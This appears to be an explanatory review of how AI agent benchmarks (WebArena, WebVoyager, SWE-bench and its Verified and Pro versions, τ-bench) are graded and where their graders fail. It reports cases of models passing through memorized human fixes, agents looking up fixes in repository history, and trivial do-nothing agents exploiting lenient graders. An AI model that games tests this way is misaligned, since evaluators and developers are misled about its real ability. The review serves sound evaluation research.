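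The samples are small. With the statistical method Dong and colleagues use for their overall figure, the 95% interval for false failures runs from about 10% to 42% on WebArena and from 0% to 14% on WorkArena. The audit included only failures, so it did not measure false passes. It also drew its WebArena attempts from the collection by Lù and colleagues, whose experts had found that 24% of the recorded failures were successes. The two audits agree, but they checked some of the same attempts.

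Gan and colleagues tested newer attempts and found fewer errors. In each of their four settings with GPT 5.5, reviewers overturned 9 to 14 failures, or 8% to 11% of those recorded, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The reviewers changed a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed that the agent had met the request, so they may have left some doubtful successes as failures. They did not look for false passes, so their corrections could only raise the score.

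Even after these corrections, GPT 5.5 scored lower than the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the experts. The difference probably comes from the task selection, step limits and scaffolds. In many of its failed attempts, GPT 5.5 scrolled back and forth, stopped exploring too early or left a form unfinished. A limit of 25 actions instead of 15 did not clearly help, since the corrected scores with memory alone were 57 and 58 tasks.

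### How WebArena Verified changes the checks

*WebArena Verified* keeps the original sites but revises the tasks and repairs their graders. It audits all 812 tasks, rewrites ambiguous instructions and corrects faulty reference answers. The revision reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested.

The agent now has to answer in a structured format. It states whether it retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded. If it failed, it gives a reason, such as missing data or lack of permission, instead of a general "N/A". It puts any information it found in a separate field.

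ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows how this works with a request for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns 12 for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May". The grader converts the months to one format before comparing the values, so it accepts both "Jan" and "January" without using a language model. An agent that opens the right report but returns no numbers fails. The original WebArena could pass such an attempt if it checked only the final page.

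For tasks that involve navigating a site or changing something on it, the grader checks a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. If the task is to open the user's to-do list on GitLab, for example, the recording must contain a visit to the correct address. Because the grader uses this recording, researchers can regrade old attempts without restarting the websites, and small changes in a page's layout no longer break the grader.

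The new method still depends on how the agent does the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can use a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. When Baya creates a requested forum post this way, the grader misses it because the browser never sends the expected request. The authors therefore combined the original WebArena's outcome checks with the revised instructions and used 581 single-site tasks. A check of the forum's database would have found the post however the agent created it.

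The revision also includes WebArena Verified Hard, a smaller set of difficult tasks. It has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract and 258 according to ServiceNow's documentation, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which version a team used.

### Fixed copies and the live web

Self-hosted sites make tests repeatable, and they let other researchers stage attacks and policy violations without risk to the public. But they are cleaner than the real web, where a site may load slowly, return an error or cover the page with a pop-up.

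Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026), in *WAREX*, added website problems to existing benchmarks. Their tool sits between the agent and the website and alters the traffic, so researchers do not need to rewrite the agent or the benchmark. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists ordinary web failures, attacks and changing content among the conditions the tool can create. Agents' success rates dropped significantly on WebArena and two other benchmarks when these problems were added.

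This is good evidence that a score on perfectly functioning sites overstates how reliable an agent would be elsewhere. It doesn't show how much performance would drop on the real web, which would depend on how often real sites fail and in what ways. The weakness is at least partly due to training. When Kara and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from such faults, its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

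Testing agents on live websites avoids artificial faults, but the test keeps changing. WebVoyager is a widely used benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon and Google Flights. For *EMERGENCE WEBVOYAGER* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two people audited every task. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had often passed, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. About 15% asked for well-known facts or answers that a simple search would find, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, so they did little to test an agent's ability to use websites.

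Teams had handled these problems differently. One removed 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them only difficult. Another made a task easier by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Some counted a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) as a failure, while many did not report how they handled CAPTCHAs. A site could also show different pages to agents in different countries.

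Akkil and colleagues built a revised set of 535 tasks to make the results more consistent. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets dates relative to the day of the test. A person may help the agent with a CAPTCHA, and the agent may try again after an outage but not after its own mistake. Two reviewers grade every attempt using written criteria, and they agreed in 95.9% of cases.

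On this version, OpenAI's Operator, a web agent released in 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Part of this 18-point gap may reflect other changes rather than inflation in OpenAI's figure, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required agents to stay on the named site. Most of these researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops a competing web agent. Still, their audit shows that agents should not be ranked by their reported WebVoyager scores.

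Live tests are useful for checking whether an agent can cope with current websites. Fixed sites are better for measuring the effect of a new model or scaffold, because researchers can keep everything else the same. WAREX combines some advantages of both by adding controlled faults to otherwise fixed sites.

### WebArena-Pro

Kerboua and colleagues kept the self-hosted approach but increased the number of sites from 6 to 20. The new sites imitate familiar services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. The benchmark has 300 tasks, each with its own template, and 96 of them involve more than one site. Every site returns to its starting state before each task, so an earlier mistake cannot affect a later result.

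Sound and video are also new, and 79 tasks require them. In one, the agent must determine whether the maker of a winter cycling video films from a first-person point of view. An agent can request a transcript of part of a recording or still frames from it. Models that can process sound and video directly can take the segment itself as input instead.

Each task has several criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. In one task, it must learn from a chat that a client meeting has moved to the following Thursday and record this in a new file called "Client Meeting Update". The criteria are that it viewed the chat, typed the file's name, created the file and put the right information in it. The first two concern the agent's actions, so an agent that does the task in an unexpected way may fail them. For example, it might upload a finished file and never type the name.

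To reduce such errors, most criteria get up to three checks. A program first examines the site's data or the agent's answer. If the expected result isn't there, a second program looks for patterns in the page addresses and the agent's actions. If that fails too, a language model reviews the attempt and decides. When a result has only one possible form, such as an exact name, only the first program is used.

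This arrangement should reject fewer correct attempts than WebArena's original graders did. But an incorrect attempt can pass if any one check wrongly accepts it, and the model judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 made many mistakes. Newer judges may be more accurate, but confirming that requires comparing their verdicts with human verdicts on both passes and failures.

The best score in the November 2026 version is 62.3% (187 of 300 tasks), achieved by both OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro was five tasks behind, at 60.7%. In the benchmark's own general-purpose scaffold, the best models reached 30.3%. These were different models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. But the large Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma4 31B had the same score in that scaffold, which suggests that it may have limited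 the stronger model.

An earlier abstract of *WebArena-Pro* gave a best score of 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of 50 steps. The same model's best score in the November version is 30.3%, even though both versions have 300 tasks and 20 sites. The agent's configuration, the tasks or the grading may have changed between versions, so the rise in the top score from 37.0% to 62.3% is not a reliable measure of progress.

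## SWE-bench and the repair of real software

In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature in real software, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests written by the software's developers. The tasks and tests come from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss its faults, whereas WebArena's builders wrote their own goals and graders.

A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a new feature can describe it in a written report called an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, which contains the proposed changes and often new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request and merge it into the main version if they accept it. A resolved issue therefore often comes with a human solution and tests that can check other solutions.

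### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories, such as the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

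The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the human solution or the tests used to grade its work. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines of code to add, remove or change. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes only about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding the code to change.

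Two groups of tests grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups.

In one SymPy task, the issue is a report that the function `kernS` crashes on the string "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test makes the same call and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). The test is fair because it requires exactly the behavior requested in the issue and allows any method of fixing the bug.

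### One attempt at a Sphinx bug

Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from comments in Python code. In the task sphinx-8713, a user reports that Sphinx formats a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. The user provides code to reproduce the problem and points to the part of Sphinx they suspect.

In the human fix, the function for "Other Parameters" first checks the setting, as the function for the ordinary "Parameters" section already did. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to write patches, along with the full contents of the files that the human fix had changed, which made the prompt 1,558 lines long. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch used the new format whether the setting was on or off.

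One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the correct text. The patch failed that test, so the whole attempt failed. The patch might have satisfied the user who reported the bug, but would have created a new bug for everyone with the setting off.

### The scores of 2023

Claude 2, the best model in the first experiment, solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks (1.96%). Each model got a single prompt with files chosen by a keyword search and had to write the whole patch in one reply. It could not open files, run code or correct a mistake, so it was not working as an agent.

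Claude 2's score of 1.96% reflects the setup as much as the model's programming ability. The search for relevant files was a large part of the problem. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every file that needed a change in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of tasks when the researchers supplied the right files, and 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the human fix. Formatting mattered too, since only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code.

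Agents did much better. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), by August 2024 the best ones had reached 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks. GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files to 28.3% with CodeR, a later scaffold.

### SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a function ignores its `copy` option and asks whether this is intended. The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers settled on in a discussion that the agent cannot see, so an agent has almost no chance of passing.

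OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove such tasks. It hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how well the issue described the problem and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, with higher scores meaning worse problems. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major flaw.

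This strict rule removed 68.3% of the sample. Reviewers had marked 38.3% of tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests, and many had both problems. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI kept as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, but found only 45. Of the 500, 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the reviewers had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

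Developers soon adopted Verified as a standard test for new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best score at 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Some of the rise since 2024 came from changes in how models were tested. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly when the research group upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

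### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

As progress slowed, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining unsolved tasks were hard or faulty. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

They found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features not described in the issue. The other seven had various flaws.

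The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. In the issue, a user of a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs asks for the diagrams to show each variable's type. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which the issue does not mention. If an agent solves the problem correctly but uses another name, the test file will crash before checking anything. Three reviewers had let this task through in 2024, even though the import is visible in the test file.

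In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the issue describes. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue describes only this bug, but the original pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed this bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

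The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected for review, which were ones o3 kept failing. Because o3 would keep failing any task with an unfair test, this selection contained a larger share of flawed tasks than Verified as a whole.

If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be flawed. This is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors. The assumption that the other tasks have no flaws is probably close to true for tests that reject good solutions, because o3 repeatedly solved those tasks. But the audit could easily have missed tests that are too lenient, since these make a task easier and keep it out of the sample.

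An agent that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than three points below that. An agent could exceed 83.6% by guessing the name of a function or a missing requirement, but a few extra points at this level are weak evidence of programming ability.

### What the models had memorized

An agent could also pass an unfair test by reproducing the human solution from its training data. The repositories and the benchmark are public, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that large models had probably been trained on the tasks.

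OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. This is the most direct evidence that memory affected scores. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points. But some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and a human who used Django every day might also have remembered `edit_only`.

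OpenAI then tested three models more systematically: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out any information the tested model had about the task. It could change its approach after every reply. A separate model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much information. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases it published.

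All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django-11099 and a request for the task's text and solution. It described the bug and gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames, along with the line numbers of the change. It is hard to explain this without memorization.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, word for word. But the human fix deleted these lines, so they had been in the repository before it. A model could know them from the old code without ever having seen the fix.
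- GPT-5.2 received part of the issue for django-11451, which says that Django should not query its database when a login has no username. It wrote the same two new lines as the human developer. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before the code that looks for a username under another name, and the developer put them after it. GPT-5.2's version would lock out users of sites where people log in with an email address.

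OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model could recall, so readers cannot use the probe to correct a score. A model that recalls a fix after 15 turns of prompting also might not use it when working on the task normally. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ in ability, so comparing their developers on this evidence is risky.

Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the general claim that public data make such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026) argues that models have not memorized the answers, because scores on these benchmarks start near 0%. This is a good argument about the models of 2023. Jimenez and colleagues had also found that most of those models did about equally well on pull requests from before and after the start of 2023. But Press's argument does not cover models trained after the tasks had been online and widely discussed for two years.

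The method used to build SWE-bench offers a partial remedy, because it can turn newly resolved issues into new tasks. SWE-bench Verified, however, has kept the same 500 tasks since 2024.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too lenient. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks another part of the software.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three coding tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified and that the benchmark had counted as correct. They first ran each project's full test suite, which showed that 68 patches, or 7.8%, were wrong.

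They then looked for errors that the developers' tests would not catch. For each patch, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would pass and the human fix would fail, or vice versa. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always an error, because an issue may allow several behaviors, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

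One of the wrong patches concerned points in SymPy's geometry module. SymPy rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The patch removed the error message by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

Wang and colleagues estimate from these results that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by just over six percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because they counted none of the 51 undecided patches as errors. The table shows how the scores (in percent) change under stricter rules.

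| Tool | Reported score | After running all developer tests | Without any patch that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2 | 57.0 | 44.0 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2 | 55.6 | 40.8 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 49.2 | 38.6 |

The tools stay in the same order throughout, but LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 7.2 points to 6.4 when all developer tests are run, and to 2.2 in the last column. That column is too strict, since it removes patches that may have been good.

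Better testing can change the order of tools with similar scores. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write additional tests, and they repaired the program that reads the test results, which had often misread results longer than one line. They found 169 wrong patches that had passed on Verified. The corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries and changed 11 rankings. Amazon's coding agent, previously alone in first place, was now tied with an agent called devlo.

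Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. In one of them, a function that fits curves to data must handle missing values. The original test covers only the case where both *x* and *y* are missing. A patch by IBM's agent passed this test but crashed when only *x* was missing.

Both studies examined agents from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may write fewer wrong patches, or their mistakes may be harder for tests to catch.

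### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the bug, for example because it is needlessly long or ignores the project's conventions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares the benchmark's results with maintainers' judgments. METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

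Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes to review. All 47 had already been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For instance, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the benchmark's, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR's margins of error do not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. A rough calculation that includes this uncertainty gives a gap of 17 to 30 points.

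The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, and others because they broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem. Only the last two are errors by SWE-bench's own standard, since the benchmark was never presented as a measure of code quality. But quality matters to a company that wants to use the code, and models with similar test results can differ in it. The maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so the two were almost level on the tests, but METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models.

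METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the benchmark's, but this trend disappeared when it included only models that had been the best of their time.

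METR also checked how often tests reject good patches, the error that OpenAI had emphasized. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task, but with such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two results are also compatible because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests would reject a good solution, while METR counted good solutions that the tests had rejected. OpenAI's count therefore includes a task with an unfair test even when the model's patch is bad, and METR's does not.

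### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced this newer benchmark, which Scale AI designed to solve several of Verified's problems.

SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro leaves out fixes of that size, and its human solutions average 107 lines across four files. Its tasks come from 41 repositories and include code in JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Python.

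To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues divided the 1,865 tasks into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. The second set, 858 tasks from 12 other repositories, is withheld so that researchers can later check whether models have been tuned to the public tasks. The repositories in both sets have licenses that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter companies from training on the code, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The third set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that Scale AI bought from startups.

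Pro also gives agents more information. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would use. Given this information, an agent working on pylint-4551 would have known to call its function `get_annotation`. The added detail makes the tasks less realistic, because developers rarely get such complete instructions.

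In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on the public tasks, at 43.6%. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on those tasks and 15.7% on the startups' code. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of commercial software. Familiarity with the public repositories could also have contributed, and the comparison cannot show how much each factor mattered.

Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The starting figure is far below the 43.6% in Deng and colleagues' results, so the increase probably reflects changes in scaffolds and limits as well as better models.

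### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI examined Pro's public tasks much as it had examined Verified, but this time AI systems did more of the work. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then investigated each of these tasks several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them decide whether a competent programmer could have worked out a missing detail. A researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task.

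The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these percentages refer to the whole public set. They could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Some tests again required details that the instructions did not mention, and some instructions left out whole requirements. Other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all public tasks, compared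 with 4.1% in the agents' review.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865, of which 731 public |
| Repositories | 12 | 12 | 41 |
| Best early score | 1.96% | 33.2% | 43.6% on public tasks |
| Flawed tasks found by OpenAI | 68.3% of a sample of 1,699 | 82 of the 138 audited | 200 or 249 of the 731 public |

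Some of the broken tasks can still be passed. Leaving aside tasks with lenient tests, the agents' review found about 170 tasks that should tend to reject good solutions. If no agent could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them. It may have inferred the hidden requirements from nearby code, guessed them by luck, or found the solution during the test, a problem that a later section covers. It may also have remembered the human solution, although OpenAI's probe in February had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified and no complete fix reproduced word for word.

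OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, not to judge every possible solution. Pro's added requirements were meant to close this gap but evidently did so only in part. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models.

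### What developers reported afterwards

Pro remained in use. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes it along with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests models from different companies on Pro in the same setup, which it validated by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. Using a shared setup removes some of the differences between developers' own tests, but Pro still contains the broken tasks.

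Epoch AI still publishes results on Verified, now with the label "Flawed". It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers, and it estimates that leaving them out would change GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have also left out tasks, using 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively.

A more serious concern is that an agent can look up the human fix if the repository's history of changes extends past the date of the issue. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that Pro's official test environment had to be altered for the same reason, so its score is not directly comparable with those from developers who used the environment unchanged.

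## τ-bench and customer service under written rules

τ-bench tests whether an agent can help customers while following a company's written rules. A SWE-bench agent receives its whole request at the start, but a τ-bench agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. The customer may leave out details or ask for something that the rules forbid. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024.

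Each task involves an agent, a simulated customer and a database. The agent has tools for reading and changing the database, and its prompt contains a policy document with the company's rules. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which are hidden from the agent, describe who the customer is, what they want and how they behave. The simulated customer has no access to the agent's tool calls.

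Yao and colleagues built two domains, retail and airline. The retail domain has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cancels or changes orders and handles returns and exchanges. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Its rules are more complicated than retail's. For example, the number of free bags depends on both the passenger's membership level and the cabin.

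The tools enforce only some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error. But the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the free allowance from the policy.

### One airline conversation and its grade

In one airline task, a customer called Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If she can't change her reservation, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new flight. It is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Under the policy, passengers cannot change a basic economy reservation, and they cannot cancel one more than 24 hours after booking. A successful attempt could go like this:

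1. Mia asks to change her flight.
2. The agent looks up the reservation. It is in basic economy, and she made it at 6 p.m. the day before, 21 hours ago.
3. The agent explains that it can't change the reservation but can still cancel it and book a new one.
4. Mia agrees. The agent cancels the reservation and books a flight to San Francisco.

The grader then compares the final database with the correct one, in which the old reservation is cancelled and the new one exists. An agent would fail if it changed the original reservation or cancelled it without rebooking.

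Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. To pass, the agent must record only the return, and its messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

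Because only one final database counts as correct, the simulated customer's instructions have to specify details such as the payment method. Otherwise the customer might choose a credit card in one attempt and a gift card in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft task, read the conversations and revised the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks with one agent may have introduced some bias.

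### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, to measure this. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out a working solution from several attempts, whereas a customer service agent gets only one attempt at each request.

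Suppose an evaluator runs a task *n* times and *c* of the attempts succeed. The estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. The second subtracts from 1 the share that contain only failures. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

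With eight attempts and six successes, there are C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four. Fifteen of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Every group includes at least one success because there are only two failures, so pass@4 is 1. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, while counting groups gives an unbiased estimate.

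Pass^k can also distinguish between agents with the same success rate. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^8 of 1.7%.

### Results in 2024

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models in the first experiment, with success rates of 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

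To find out whether agents used the policy, Yao and colleagues removed it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because most retail rules are common sense. On airline tasks, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate on airline tasks barely changed, from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that the model had made little use of the rules.

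The researchers also read 40 failed retail attempts by GPT-4o. Faulty customer instructions caused four of the failures. In 20 others, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In nine it made a wrong decision, often by misunderstanding a rule, and in seven it completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The policy warns that the exchange tool works only once per order, but the agent used it for the first item alone and then couldn't exchange the second.

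Agents have improved greatly since then. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) reports that text agents with reasoning score about 85% on a corrected and extended set of tasks.

### An agent that does nothing

In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the original. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that ends every conversation immediately passes all of these tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, and none of the other 11 models from 2024 did better. In retail, the same do-nothing agent passes only 6% of tasks.

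Measuring reliability makes this agent look even better. It passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks is 38% for every *k*, while a real agent's pass^k usually falls as *k* increases.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, because some tasks require no change to the database and are graded only on whether the agent's messages contain certain text. That is one more airline task and four more retail tasks.

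Customer service agents need to know when to refuse a request, so these tasks belong in the benchmark. But the grader doesn't check whether the agent refused, so an agent that promised a refund and never issued it would also pass. Reporting separate scores for requests to fulfil and requests to refuse would at least reveal an agent that does nothing, and checking the agent's final message could catch the false promise.

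### Errors in the answer key

Other tasks had wrong answers. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task for Amazon and released a corrected version, τ-bench Verified. They estimate that errors had limited scores to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

In one retail task, the answer key required the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, it required the agent to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the reservation, and this passenger wanted to do neither.

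The customer's instructions were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

The table shows the success rates of three models before and after the corrections, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
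|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
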